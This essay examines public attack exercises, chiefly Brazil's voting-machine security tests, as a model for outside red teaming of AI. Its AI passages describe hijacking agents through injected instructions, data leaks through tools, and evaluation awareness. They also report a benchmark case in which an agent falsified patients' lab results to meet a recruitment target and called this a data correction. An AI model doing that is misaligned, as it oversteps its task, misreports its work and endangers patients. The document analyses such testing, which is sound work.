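# Government-Run Public Attack Exercises as a Model for Testing AI Systems from Outside

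## What a public attack exercise is and what trust it is meant to support

A public attack exercise is an event in which an authority invites outsiders to attack a system under published rules and reports the results. Since 2009, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE, its Portuguese initials) has held events in which citizens try to break into the country's voting machines and related software. Swiss authorities and the US Department of Defense have also invited attacks on their own systems, and since 2024 public bodies in the United States and Singapore have helped run comparable exercises on AI models.

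In a public attack exercise, a state lets outsiders attack a system and publishes the results. Outsiders may notice flaws the builders missed, and the builders can repair them before anyone exploits them. It is less clear whether the results should make the public trust the system more. If the attackers find nothing, the system may be sound, or they may have had too little time. Finding and repairing a serious flaw could reassure one citizen that the process works and convince another that the system was never safe.

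The same question arises for AI, where most testing happens inside companies. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that most people able to run expert tests at scale work for AI laboratories. They want public bodies to help provide outside testing through exercises open to ordinary residents. Several of them belong to Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the exercises they describe, so they have a stake in the idea.

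### Five features

Public attack exercises differ mainly in who organizes them, who may enter, what is in scope, who judges the findings, and what the organizer publishes and retests. Brazil's Public Security Test illustrates all five features. The country's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) sets out the test's rules on a web page, *Public safety tests (PSTs)*, and in a booklet on the latest edition, *Teste público de segurança dos sistemas eleitorais 2025* (2025).

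The TSE organizes the exercise and also develops the software under attack. Its staff fill both the committee that plans the event and the committee that sets the procedures. Any Brazilian aged 18 or over may apply to enter, alone or in a group of up to three. Each applicant must write a test plan describing the attack step by step, and the procedures committee must approve the plan before anyone can try it.

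The scope of a test is the components, attackers, tools and time that its rules allow. The 2025 list of components covered the programs that load the machines, record the votes and transmit the results, along with one machine model, the UE2022. The TSE planned to use four models in the 2026 election, and the UE2022 made up a little over a third of its stock. The 2025 results are therefore evidence about the UE2022 and any software the other models share with it. The rules on attackers matter as much as the list of components, because if participants may act only as outsiders, the exercise leaves out insider attacks, meaning attacks by people with authorized access such as developers or election officials.

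A finding is a weakness that a participant reports and the organizer's evaluators accept, so the evaluators control what enters the record. In Brazil, the evaluators are a committee with members from universities, the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, the bar association, Congress, the Federal Police and the Brazilian Computer Society, plus an engineer and an appointee of the court's president. The committee is broad, but it can judge only the attacks that the court's staff let through, so an outside observer has to look at both the staff's screening and the committee's evaluation.

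All the evaluators sign a partial and a final report. The TSE posts both online and later publishes a compendium of the whole edition. When an attack succeeds, the TSE's engineers change the system, and the participants return to repeat the attack on the corrected version in a Confirmation Test. Without this test, the public would have only the TSE's word that the repair worked. The TSE scheduled the test for May 2026, before that year's election.

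### Bug bounties, private audits and in-house red teams

Bug bounties, private audits and red teaming also have people attack a system in order to improve it. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It can run all year and attract far more people than a week-long exercise in Brasília, but the system's owner normally decides which reports qualify and whether to share them with anyone else. In a private audit, a contract sets the hired examiner's access, which is sometimes deeper than any public participant gets. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an adversary would, and AI companies commonly do it with their own staff or with contractors.

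| | Public attack exercise | Bug bounty | Private audit | Company red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | A public authority | The system's owner | The owner, or a regulator | The company |
| Entry | Outsiders who meet published conditions | Anyone who accepts the terms, or invited researchers | The hired auditor | Staff and contractors |
| Scope | Published rules for one event | The owner's list, usually with no end date | The contract | The company's priorities |
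| Judging | Evaluators whom the authority names | The owner | The auditor | The company |
| Publication and retest | A public report and, at best, a repeat of the attack | The owner's choice | Usually the client's choice | The company's choice |

Kennedy and colleagues discuss several objections to in-house red teaming. Testers may know too much about what they are testing, they tend to work from the developer's categories of harm and miss those that users would name, and the teams may be too alike in background. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who do this work, one interviewee's team works through a predetermined list of keywords, which limits the harms it can assess. A single interview cannot establish how common this is, but it illustrates how an employer can narrow a test without outsiders knowing.

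A company's team with months of access may well find more flaws than visitors to a public exercise with a few days. The advantage of the public exercise, if it has one, is that outsiders can see the rules, the judges and the outcome. The categories also overlap, since a government can pay bounties and a company can publish an audit. In such cases, the five features are a better guide than the label.

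### How a Brazilian voting machine works

*Software Vulnerabilities in the Brazilian Voting Machine*, which Aranha, Karam and colleagues wrote after taking part in the 2012 test, describes the machine as two terminals joined by a cable. At one terminal, an election official identifies the voter by registration number or fingerprint. At the other, the voter casts the vote, which the machine records electronically. Before voting opens, the machine prints a "zero tape" meant to show that it holds no votes yet. After voting closes, it prints the totals for each candidate and writes three files to a memory device: a digital copy of the totals, a log of events, and a shuffled list of the individual votes. Officials send these files over a private network to a central system, which totals the national result. The voter never checks a paper record of the vote. The TSE runs the election and has had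 full responsibility for the software since 2006.

This design relies heavily on the software. If the program stored a vote wrongly, the printed totals would repeat the mistake, and there would be no independent record of voters' choices to expose it. Aranha and colleagues therefore called for a way to audit the result that does not depend on the software being right. TSE's *Como funciona o Teste de Integridade* (2026) describes a separate check, a public procedure that compares paper ballots filled in by hand with the electronic system's result. Those are test ballots, so a voter still cannot confirm a particular vote. In TSE's *Entrevista* (2026), the court's technology secretary states that not even the court can alter the system after sealing it. The statement may be accurate, but it comes from the institution that wrote the software and covers only the period after the sealing.

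### What AI red teaming looks for

Red teaming came to AI from the military and from cybersecurity. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a background in either field knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and AI practice has lost touch with much of what cybersecurity had learned. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The entry adds that the work often takes place in a controlled environment and together with the developers. It does not require outsiders or a public report, so a company can truthfully announce that it red-teamed a model without involving anyone from outside. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology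 (CSET) also objects that people use the term for every kind of AI testing, when red teaming is one phase in a longer process.

The most familiar target is a harmful answer, meaning text that a model ought to refuse to write or advice that would hurt someone who followed it. A second is leaked data, as when a model reveals private information from its training material or from documents it can read. NIST (2025) lists both privacy breaches and the poisoning of training data in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Newer systems add a third target, control of an AI agent, which is a model that can act through tools, for instance by sending email or running programs. An attacker may be able to hijack an agent by slipping instructions into something it reads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that examines advanced models, found in tests that models from the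 Chinese company DeepSeek were easier than leading US models to trick into sending phishing emails, running malicious software and giving away login details. Checking only the model's answers would miss some of these attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent can reply politely while it passes data out through a tool.

How well a model resists old attacks is a poor guide to how well it will resist new ones. When NIST's testers tried an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a now-outdated model from 2024, it resisted the hijacking attacks from earlier evaluations far better than its predecessor had. The testers then devised new attacks for that model, and the success rate rose sharply. This is a reason to bring in inventive outsiders, who may try attacks the developer has not tested.

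AI exercises depend more on their judges' discretion than voting tests do. In a simulated election, testers can check the machine's totals against the votes cast. Whether an AI's answer is harmful depends on who asked and where, and Kennedy and colleagues take seriously the criticism that the standard lists of harms are too general to apply without regard to local norms. Two panels could therefore count different numbers of findings in the same transcript.

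### Trust and trustworthiness

Citizens need to distinguish trust from trustworthiness when they interpret such an exercise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, so people may distrust a voting machine that counts perfectly or trust one that is rigged. The entry also distinguishes trust from mere reliance, since a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but only a person can betray them. On that view, the trust at stake in a Brazilian election is largely trust in the TSE and its staff. An attack exercise tests their competence through how well the machine holds up, and their honesty through how they treat people whose attacks succeed.

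In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that we need trust because guarantees are incomplete. Simply increasing trust is therefore a poor goal, since some of it will go to people who do not deserve it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she argues that the aim should be trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused". Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* applies this to inspection, arguing that an audit deserves our trust only if it can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness. An attack exercise has to meet the same condition to support trust.

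According to O'Neill, a system of accountability has two jobs, which are to give an institution reasons to behave well and to give non-experts usable evidence about whether it does. A public attack exercise might do only the first, if it pushes programmers to write better code but produces a technical report that hardly any voter can follow. Publishing more pages would not help. In the 2002 lectures, O'Neill argues that floods of information can leave people more confused, and that trust grows where they can trace a claim to its source and run some check on it, or where independent people with enough time and experience have judged the evidence. Most voters will never read source code, but they can ask whether the people who read it, attacked it and ruled on the attacks were free to report bad news. They would still have to trust somebody, and O'Neill accepts that there is no complete answer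 to the question of who guards the guardians.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether people trust a system. O'Neill is wary of polls, which record what people say, and prefers to look at what they do when they have a choice. Voting in Brazil is compulsory and nearly everyone uses the same machines, so voters have little choice and high turnout is not evidence of trust or distrust.

Justified trust rests on good evidence that the system deserves it, not on confidence alone. It can still be mistaken, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because good evidence can be misleading. Writers on AI use the related terms loosely. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes warranted, justified, well-placed and responsible trust, and ties "justified" to how a person behaves toward the system, whereas philosophers tie it to evidence.

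*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) offers a more practical test, which counts trust in a model as warranted if the trust would change with the model's trustworthiness. A user who trusts a program because its screen looks professional would go on trusting it if its predictions got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even when the program is good. To apply the test to an attack exercise, suppose the TSE had put a badly flawed machine through the same event, with the same participants, rules and judges. If the final report would have been just as reassuring, it gives voters no reason to trust the sound machine either. If the participants would probably have found the flaws, and the evaluators would have published them, then a reassuring report is some evidence of a good machine.

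## What an attack test can prove in principle

A successful break-in proves that a voting machine had a flaw, but a failed attempt does not prove that it has none. Microsoft's Cormac Herley generalized this argument in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). Calling a system secure means that certain bad things will not happen to it at any time in the future, so nobody can observe that the claim is true. A system may go years without a break-in because it is safe or because nobody has found its flaw.

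Defining security more narrowly helps only a little. Testers can check whether a system meets an organizer's list of security goals, but an attacker may use a method that nobody thought to include. Mathematical proofs of security have a similar limit. Herley considers some vital, but points out that each begins with assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do.

An attack test can refute, but not prove, the claim that a system's defences are sufficient. It is even less help in deciding whether a particular defence is necessary, because showing that a defence is unnecessary would require a system known to be secure without it. Herley concludes that defences tend to accumulate, because each new attack is a reason to add one but no observation is a reason to remove one.

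### What a clean result is worth

A test that falls short of proof may still provide good evidence. How good can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from new evidence. If half of 200 voting systems have a serious flaw, one picked at random has a 50% chance of being flawed. Suppose all 200 go through an attack test that catches the flaw 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The testers catch 90 of the 100 flawed systems. Of the 110 systems that pass, 10 are flawed, so a system that passes has about a 9% chance of being flawed. If the test caught the flaw only 20% of the time, 80 flawed systems would pass alongside the 100 sound ones, and the chance would still be about 44%.

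If a test would catch a flaw with probability *d*, a clean result lowers the chance that the flaw exists from 50% to (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

| Test | Chance of catching the flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong test | 90% | about 9% |
| Weak test | 20% | about 44% |
| Flaw outside the scope | 0% | 50% |
| Strong test, but the organizer approves 35% of relevant plans at random | 31.5% | about 41% |

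These figures are illustrations, not estimates for Brazil's test or any other. The last row also assumes that only one test plan would expose the flaw. If several plans would each expose it, rejecting plans at random is less likely to prevent its discovery.

Real organizers do not reject plans at random, so an approval rate is hard to interpret without the reasons for the refusals. A test keeps nearly all its power if organizers reject only hopeless plans. But even with a high approval rate, an otherwise strong test becomes almost worthless if they reject the plans most likely to embarrass them.

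Repeating a weak test helps if each round has an independent chance of finding the flaw. If the chance that a flaw exists starts at 50%, five independent tests that each have a 20% detection rate and find nothing would lower it to about 25%. In practice, rounds with the same rules and similar participants will tend to miss the same flaws, and no number of rounds will reveal a flaw that the scope always excludes.

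A reader's initial suspicion matters too. A clean result from the strong test would lower a 10% suspicion of a serious flaw to about 1%, but would lower a 90% suspicion only to about 47%. Two citizens can therefore read the same honest report, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to trust the machine.

### Counting trials without a failure

AI developers often report test results as counts, such as thousands of harmful requests without a single harmful answer. Statisticians have a simple rule for bounding the failure rate after such a result. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Three thousand random trials without a failure therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure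 rate.

The rule is familiar in medicine. The article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns surgeons against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer to use Bayes' rule to combine the count with whatever else the analyst knows. They point out that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to a worse decision when someone later relies on it.

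A test that finds no violations can still leave a wide margin of uncertainty. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents in 40 workplace scenarios where a performance target conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. Each scenario had two wordings. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, had no violations in 80 runs. The 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on its violation rate at just under 4% for 80 trials. But two wordings of one scenario are not independent trials, so Li and colleagues counted the 40 scenarios instead and, using a slightly stricter formula, got a bound of 8.8%. They also caution that the benchmark cannot show how often agents misbehave in real use.

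The rule does not hold when attackers choose the inputs, because it assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the system will face. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a billion. Three thousand random requests would almost certainly miss it, and the 0.1% bound would be correct for ordinary users. But an attacker who found that one request could send it repeatedly.

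*On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) explains that voting machines have the same weakness, since malicious software could behave correctly throughout a routine test and misbehave only after a signal that no sensible tester would try. Organizers of an attack exercise invite participants because they choose their own inputs, but this means that nobody can convert their failed attempts into a failure rate. Thousands of attempts by beginners may be weaker evidence than a week's work by one expert.

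### Three differences between a voting machine and an AI model

These limits apply to any software. AI models are even harder to test, because their answers vary between runs, no complete specification exists to check them against, and an update can undo a fix.

A voting machine should print the same totals every time it receives the same votes, but a language model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with varying degrees of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests produced different outcomes in different runs, such as a refusal in one and a partial answer in another. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, 5% to 12% did. Larsen attributes these remaining differences to small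 variations in the hardware's arithmetic and to errors by the AI judge that classified the answers. The percentages may not apply to the much larger models that most people use.

Random variation makes it harder to confirm a repair by repeating the attack, as participants do in Brazil's Confirmation Test. If an attack on an AI model worked one time in ten and the repair changed nothing, a single repeat would still fail 90% of the time, and the organizer could wrongly announce a successful fix. Requiring 29 failures in a row would reduce the chance of this mistake to below 5%. The 3/*n* rule does work here, because the attack stays the same and the randomness comes from the model. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security weaknesses in AI-written code, recommends reporting results for both single and repeated attempts, since the number of attempts affected which model families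 appeared to improve.

Testers also need to know what counts as a failure. Aranha and colleagues report that the rules of Brazil's 2012 test defined a failure as a violation of the system's specification, and fraud as deliberate interference with the integrity or anonymity of the votes. A machine that adds up the votes wrongly has plainly failed, though people may argue over borderline cases. AI developers also publish specifications, usually long documents describing how a model should behave. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), these often contain contradictions, gaps and unclear trade-offs, so whoever rates the model's answers has a lot of discretion.

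*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's own specification. Cases in which all five frequently broke the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in situations where the models' answers diverged sharply. Three leading models judged which answers complied but agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the same principles differently. In some cases, very different answers all passed. Organizers of an AI exercise can reduce such disagreements by publishing their definition of a failure beforehand, though the result will then apply only to failures that fit the definition.

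An election authority can also freeze its software before the vote, whereas AI developers keep changing theirs. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that scores for earlier models may differ slightly from those it published before, because it continually modifies the models. Training that corrects one behaviour can disturb another. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes repairs that remove a visible behaviour but leave traces that can resurface when a user rephrases the request or a developer trains the model further.

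Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their successors. The rate of violations rose in four cases and fell in five. Seven of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The other two were increases, from 40% to 63% between versions 4.1 and 4.20 of xAI's Grok, and from 6% to 21% between versions 5.1 and 5.5 of OpenAI's GPT.

Developers can guard against such reversals. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in 2026, against jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing. *ReSI* (2026) put four models through repeated attacks and retraining. The models became more resistant without losing their existing defences, although the experiments covered only a limited number of rounds.

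*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to detect silent changes. The developer sends the same requests to the old and new versions of a model and measures how often the outcome changes, for example from a refusal to an answer. This misses cases where the model still answers but gives a worse answer, so the developer must also score the content. A government could require this retest after every major update, because its report may otherwise soon describe a version that is no longer in use.

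### Checking the result instead of the software

Voting researchers have proposed a way to rely less on testing. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, call a voting system software-independent if an undetected error or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election outcome. Rivest (2008), in a later paper with the same title, sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

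Rivest tests whether a voting system is software-independent by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all its software. If the adversary could then change the result without fear of detection, the system fails. A system in which voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them passes. Even if the scanner is faulty or malicious, officials can count a sample of the ballots by hand and will probably notice a wrong outcome. The check only has to be likely enough to work. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without rerunning the election, as they can by recounting the paper ballots. He presented the same idea in *Evidence-Based Elections and Software Independence* at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, in 2025.

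Brazil's machine fails the thought experiment because voters never check a paper record of their votes. Rivest thinks it is reasonable to ban such systems. On this view, authorities that certify them anyway should publish the source code and require a formal proof that the software is correct, a much stricter standard than a few days of attacks by outsiders.

Rivest is also sceptical of parallel testing, in which officials run test votes through a machine to see whether it counts them properly. Officials would have to test very extensively at every election to detect errors reliably, and malicious software might receive a signal that distinguishes a test from a real vote. Brazil's Integrity Test, which uses hand-filled test ballots, is broadly a parallel test.

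Attack tests would still be useful in a country with paper ballots. A recount can correct a wrong total, but it cannot restore the secrecy of a vote or help someone who left without voting because the machine had stopped working. Outsiders who look for weaknesses in the voting system before an election may prevent both harms.

### Audits as ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), raised a different doubt about inspections. According to LSE, Power was the first to identify how far auditing had spread beyond its historical role, in the paper *The Audit Explosion* and the book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. Power warned that an audit can become a ritual, valued because it has taken place. Organizations learn to produce whatever the auditors look for, and the certificate reassures everyone whether or not the underlying work is good.

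A public attack exercise could likewise become a formality. The organizer might repeat it before every election with the same narrow scope, cite the number of participants as proof of openness, and approve only attacks that its engineers expect the system to withstand. In the Bayesian example, a test with no chance of catching the flaw leaves an observer's estimate at 50%, however many people attend. Software independence does not remove this danger, because officials can also make a count of paper ballots a formality by ignoring any mismatch.

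People can defend almost any security measure by saying that things would have been worse without it, so Herley asks them to specify the conditions under which it should make an observable difference. The organizer of an attack test could apply this safeguard by planting known flaws in a copy of the system and announcing beforehand what share of them participants should find. The result would give a rough estimate of the detection rate, which the Bayesian calculation needs and an ordinary report leaves out. The estimate would be rough because planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Inspection can become a ritual, but this is not inevitable, and Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, accepts that auditing can add value.

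### What could play the part of a recount for AI

A recount works because paper ballots record voters' choices independently of the counting software, and because everyone agrees on what a correct count is. Some uses of AI come close to meeting both conditions. When a model writes a mathematical proof that a separate program can check, readers have to trust the checker and the statement of the theorem, but not the model. If a model sorts applications for a public benefit, officials could keep the original forms and decide a random sample again by hand, as election officials count a sample of ballots.

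One of Li and colleagues' scenarios shows how an independent record could help with AI agents. The agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. One model, MiniMax M2.7, overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they would qualify, and described this as correcting data errors. Anyone who checked only the database would have found 55 eligible patients. A copy of the results that the agent could not alter would have exposed the falsification, as paper ballots can expose a false count. Staff could also have used the copy to restore the records, although that would not undo any harm to a patient who had already entered the trial.

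Many of the harms that AI red teams look for cannot be corrected afterward in the way a recount can correct a wrong vote tally. Developers cannot take back a dangerous answer they find in the logs or retrieve data that an agent has leaked. Often there is also no agreed correct answer to compare the system's output with.

Using a second AI model to check the first can leave errors undetected if both models make them. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four AI judges used by Li and colleagues agreed on whether a violation had occurred. But no human verified their scores, and the judges may have agreed because they share the same blind spots. Rivest raised a related objection to running voting systems from different vendors side by side. He argued that this would be hard to arrange and that the result would probably still depend on software.

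Testing before release therefore matters more for many AI systems than for an election with paper ballots, but it is also less reliable. In a note it added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advises readers to consider such results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This problem resembles Rivest's worry about voting software that can tell a test from an election.

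### Repairs and deterrence

A test may make a system more secure even if it cannot show that the system is secure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims, like scientific theories, should develop through counterexamples. A successful attack gives engineers a specific flaw to fix, and fixing it properly improves the system's security even if the test would have missed most other flaws.

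Routine checks of American voting machines offer some support for this reply. Before each election, officials run a known set of ballots through the machines and compare the totals. Walker, Bajaj and colleagues (2022), in *Logic and Accuracy Testing*, found that every state requires such a check, though some checks are much more rigorous than others. *Improving the Security of United States Elections with Robust Optimization* (2023) acknowledges that the checks cannot detect malicious software that misbehaves only after testing, but argues that they are still worthwhile because they can catch other attacks before voting starts and many attackers lack the skill to evade them. An attack exercise could likewise remove the easier routes into a system and leave only the harder ones.

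The prospect of a test may also make programmers more careful. Suppose, in the Bayesian example, that this care lowered the starting probability of a serious flaw from 50% to 30%. A clean result from the weak test would then leave a probability of about 26%, instead of 44%, and most of the drop from 50% would have come before the test began. However, an outside observer can't tell from a clean report whether the programmers took this extra care.

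Rivest observes that detection can deter people when others can identify them and hold them to account. Programmers have less reason to be careful if the organizer can keep an embarrassing attack out of the test or play down the finding. A dishonest insider has little to fear from an exercise that allows only outside attacks.

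## Brazil's voting-machine tests: the official record

The TSE decides which attacks enter its Public Security Test and helps decide what the results mean. Its own documents show how it has used that control. Resolution 23.444, from April 2015, governs the test, and a public call sets the dates, scope and conditions of each edition. The court issued the most recent call, *Edital de Chamamento Público nº 10/2025*, in June 2025 to test the systems for the 2026 election.

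### The committees

The president of the TSE appoints four committees for each edition, two of which affect the results. The regulating committee approves registrations and test plans, hears appeals against its own refusals, and decides what participants may bring into the room. The evaluating committee rules on the weaknesses participants report. The other two organize the event and handle publicity.

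Court staff make up the regulating committee. When the TSE (2026) changed some of its members in May 2026, the order named a representative of the technology department, whose engineers have to fix the flaws that participants find. Such members know enough to judge a participant's plan, but they also help decide who may attack their own department's work and how they may do it.

Most members of the evaluating committee come from outside the court. The TSE's *Relatório Parcial da Comissão Avaliadora* (2025) lists eight outside members, including three information-security academics and an auditor from the Federal Court of Accounts, and one judge from the office of the TSE's president. Under the TSE's order of May 2026, however, the judge from the president's office appears to chair the committee while also coordinating the whole test. The person running the test would therefore help evaluate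 it, although the outside members could outvote the chair.

### From registration to an approved plan

Online registration for the 2025 edition ran from 30 June to 18 July, and the TSE scheduled a public hearing on YouTube to explain the rules. Applicants had to prove only their age and nationality, and they could enter on behalf of a university or company if they had a letter from it. At the end of September, the court fixed the version of the software that participants would attack and sealed it in a ceremony they could attend.

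Each participant could then spend up to five working days reading the source code during a two-week period in October. They had to use a viewing program supplied by the TSE and could not copy or print any of the code. Their notes had to stay inside the test environment, where the regulating committee could review them. The court offered to pay for travel if its budget allowed, but it reserved the right to admit only one member of each group. These conditions made it difficult to review a large program thoroughly. Participants still had far more access than an ordinary outside attacker would have, and at least one of the 2025 findings came from reading the code.

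Each entry could submit up to five test plans, due a week after the inspection ended. In its call, the TSE lists five grounds for rejecting a plan: it does not serve the test's objectives, falls outside the listed components, concerns something on a list of exclusions, has unclear aims, or could endanger people or equipment. Most of these are ordinary conditions for a safe and orderly event, but the first is broad, so its effect depends on how the committee interprets it.

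A participant whose plan was rejected had two days to appeal, and the appeal went back to the regulating committee. The TSE's list of results for 2025 shows one appeal, which succeeded. The participant later carried out the plan, testing how the file-receiving system copes with many submissions at once, and found nothing. The successful appeal shows that the committee was willing to change its mind, but nobody outside it reviewed the refusals that stood.

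The exclusions cover large parts of the election. Participants could not attack fingerprint identification, the system that adds up the national result, the court's servers and databases, the generation of cryptographic keys, or the adhesive seals that show whether someone has tampered with a machine. The call also rules out attempts to overload or destroy equipment. Some of these exclusions protect the event, since a participant who disabled a server would stop everyone else's work.

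Participants also could not alter the source code or attack the environment where the TSE turns it into working programs. Both would give a dishonest developer an excellent opportunity to tamper with the software. The exercise did include some insider attacks. One plan in the evaluators' report simulated an administrator with support access at a regional electoral court, and another assumed a developer who already knew the transmission system. Participants carried out both and reported no findings. The 2025 edition therefore provides some evidence about insiders who misuse access to the finished system, but none about insiders who tamper with the software before the TSE seals it.

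### The attack week

Participants worked at the TSE's headquarters in Brasília from 1 to 5 December 2025, with 41 hours scheduled over one afternoon and four full days. They could bring their own equipment if the regulating committee authorized it, but not phones or anything else that connects to the internet. They needed permission and a valid licence for each piece of software, and a TSE technician supervised the installation. They did online research on the court's computers under supervision.

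In the TSE's *Relatório Parcial do Teste Público de Segurança dos Sistemas Eleitorais 2025* (2025), the regulating committee reports that participants filed 269 forms in five days. They used 121 of these to request permission to bring in equipment, materials or software, and 63 to ask the organizers to relax a security measure. Relaxing a measure can make a test more informative, because a participant stuck at the first barrier learns nothing about the second. The committee does not say how many requests it granted, which would show how much freedom the participants had in practice.

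Participants could apply for an extra day and nobody did, so the short week may have limited them less than it seems. But they carried out ten of their plans only in part, and they may have thought one more day was too little to be worth requesting.

Any change of plan also needed the committee's approval. Participants altered five plans during the week and proposed two new ones, both of which the committee rejected. In 2023, it had approved at least four plans proposed during the event, according to the TSE's general report on that edition. The committee's report does not include its reasons for the two refusals in 2025, and they may have been sound. Still, people often get their best ideas for an attack once they have the machine in front of them, and an organizer who rejects late plans will lose some of those ideas.

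### Judging the results and checking the repairs

At the end of the week, participants report what they did and must suggest a remedy for each weakness they found. The TSE's call uses the terms *failure* and *fraud* to judge these reports, as the 2012 rules did. Under these definitions, a failure does not affect the destination or anonymity of votes, and a fraud leaves no perceptible trace. The call also defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that compromises a security barrier but is not enough to redirect or reveal votes, or one that would leave identifiable traces if used to do so.

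An attack can therefore count as a finding even if it is far from affecting an election result. This makes the test more useful to engineers, who want to know about small defects, but it also makes the number of findings a poor measure of danger.

The court can describe the results before the participants can. It presents them at a closing event on the last day, but participants may not speak publicly about any weakness until the evaluating committee publishes its partial report. In 2025 that report was due on 18 December, 13 days after the closing event. The call also requires participants to "maintain ethical conduct" in what they say afterward, but doesn't define the phrase.

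Participants who return for the Confirmation Test may read the source code again, but they may adapt their original attack only as far as the corrections require. If they agree that the corrections work, they sign a statement saying so. If not, they can submit an objection within ten days, and the court must answer it before the final reports come out.

Two of these rules limit what the session can prove. Repeating the original attack can show that the original route is closed, but not that a slightly different one is. And if nobody from an entry attends, the call treats its finding as fixed, although their absence is not evidence that the repair works. A final report that lists a weakness as resolved is therefore hard to interpret unless it also records who came back to test it.

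The TSE scheduled the 2025 edition's Confirmation Test for 13–15 May 2026, both committees' final reports for 22 June and the compendium for 31 July, all before the first round of the election on 4 October.

### Eight editions

The table gives the figures available for each edition, and a dash marks a missing figure, not a zero.

| Edition | People | Test plans | Findings | Confirmation Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
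| 2009 | — | — | — | — |
| 2012 | — | — | — | — |
| 2016 | — | — | — | — |
| 2017 | — | — | — | — |
| 2019 | — | — | — | — |
| 2021 | 39 approved | — | 5 | May 2022; five plans repeated |
| 2023 | 85 approved at the first stage | 35 listed | — | 15–17 May 2024 |
| 2025 | 149 registered, 31 selected, 26 attended | 109 submitted, 38 approved, 29 carried out | Four plans with findings, three of them due for a retest | Scheduled for 13–15 May 2026; no result found |

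The gaps weaken the evidence. The regulating committee's report on the 2025 edition lists the years of the earlier editions but gives none of their results. Participants wrote their own accounts of the 2012 and 2017 editions, but voters need comparable official figures for every edition to judge whether the system has improved since 2009.

Before the attack week, the TSE approved 39 people in 2021, 85 in 2023 and 149 in 2025. The figures for 2021 and 2023 come from Itabira Online, a local news site. Interest in the test has clearly grown, but only 26 people came to Brasília to attack the system in 2025, so a headline about record registration greatly overstates the scrutiny that the machines received.

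### What the 2025 participants found

The 149 people formed 122 entries: 106 individuals and 16 groups. They submitted 109 plans, and the regulating committee approved 38, or 35%. No entry could submit more than five plans, so at least 22 entries submitted plans. Only 17 had a plan approved, so the committee rejected every plan from at least five entries. The call had set a limit of 15 entries, with a public draw if more qualified. The committee does not mention a draw, but two individuals with approved plans never arrived, which left 15 entries.

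The more important gap is that neither of the December 2025 reports lists the 71 plans the committee did not approve or gives the reasons for refusal, so readers cannot tell whether those plans were hopeless or promising. Publishing their titles with a one-line reason for each refusal would let outside experts judge, and would take the court very little work.

Participants filed six forms reporting supposed findings. The evaluating committee discussed findings from four plans and sent three of them to the Confirmation Test. Neither committee explained how the six forms relate to the four plans. One plan may have produced several forms, or the evaluators may have rejected some forms without comment.

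The first of the three plans concerned the software that moves files and receives them from the voting machines. A safety check on the files was incomplete, but the participant failed to exploit the weakness because other defences blocked the attempt first.

A second plan exposed a weakness in the program that election staff use to prepare the machines. An ordinary user could see the contents of folders that the program was supposed to hide. The evaluators confirmed that the user could only view lists of files, not change or run anything. They still wanted it fixed, because such information can help someone prepare a later attack. According to its title, the plan would affect the confidentiality and integrity of votes. The regulating committee's report repeats that title without describing the result, so someone who read only that report could easily think the participants had achieved far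 more than they did.

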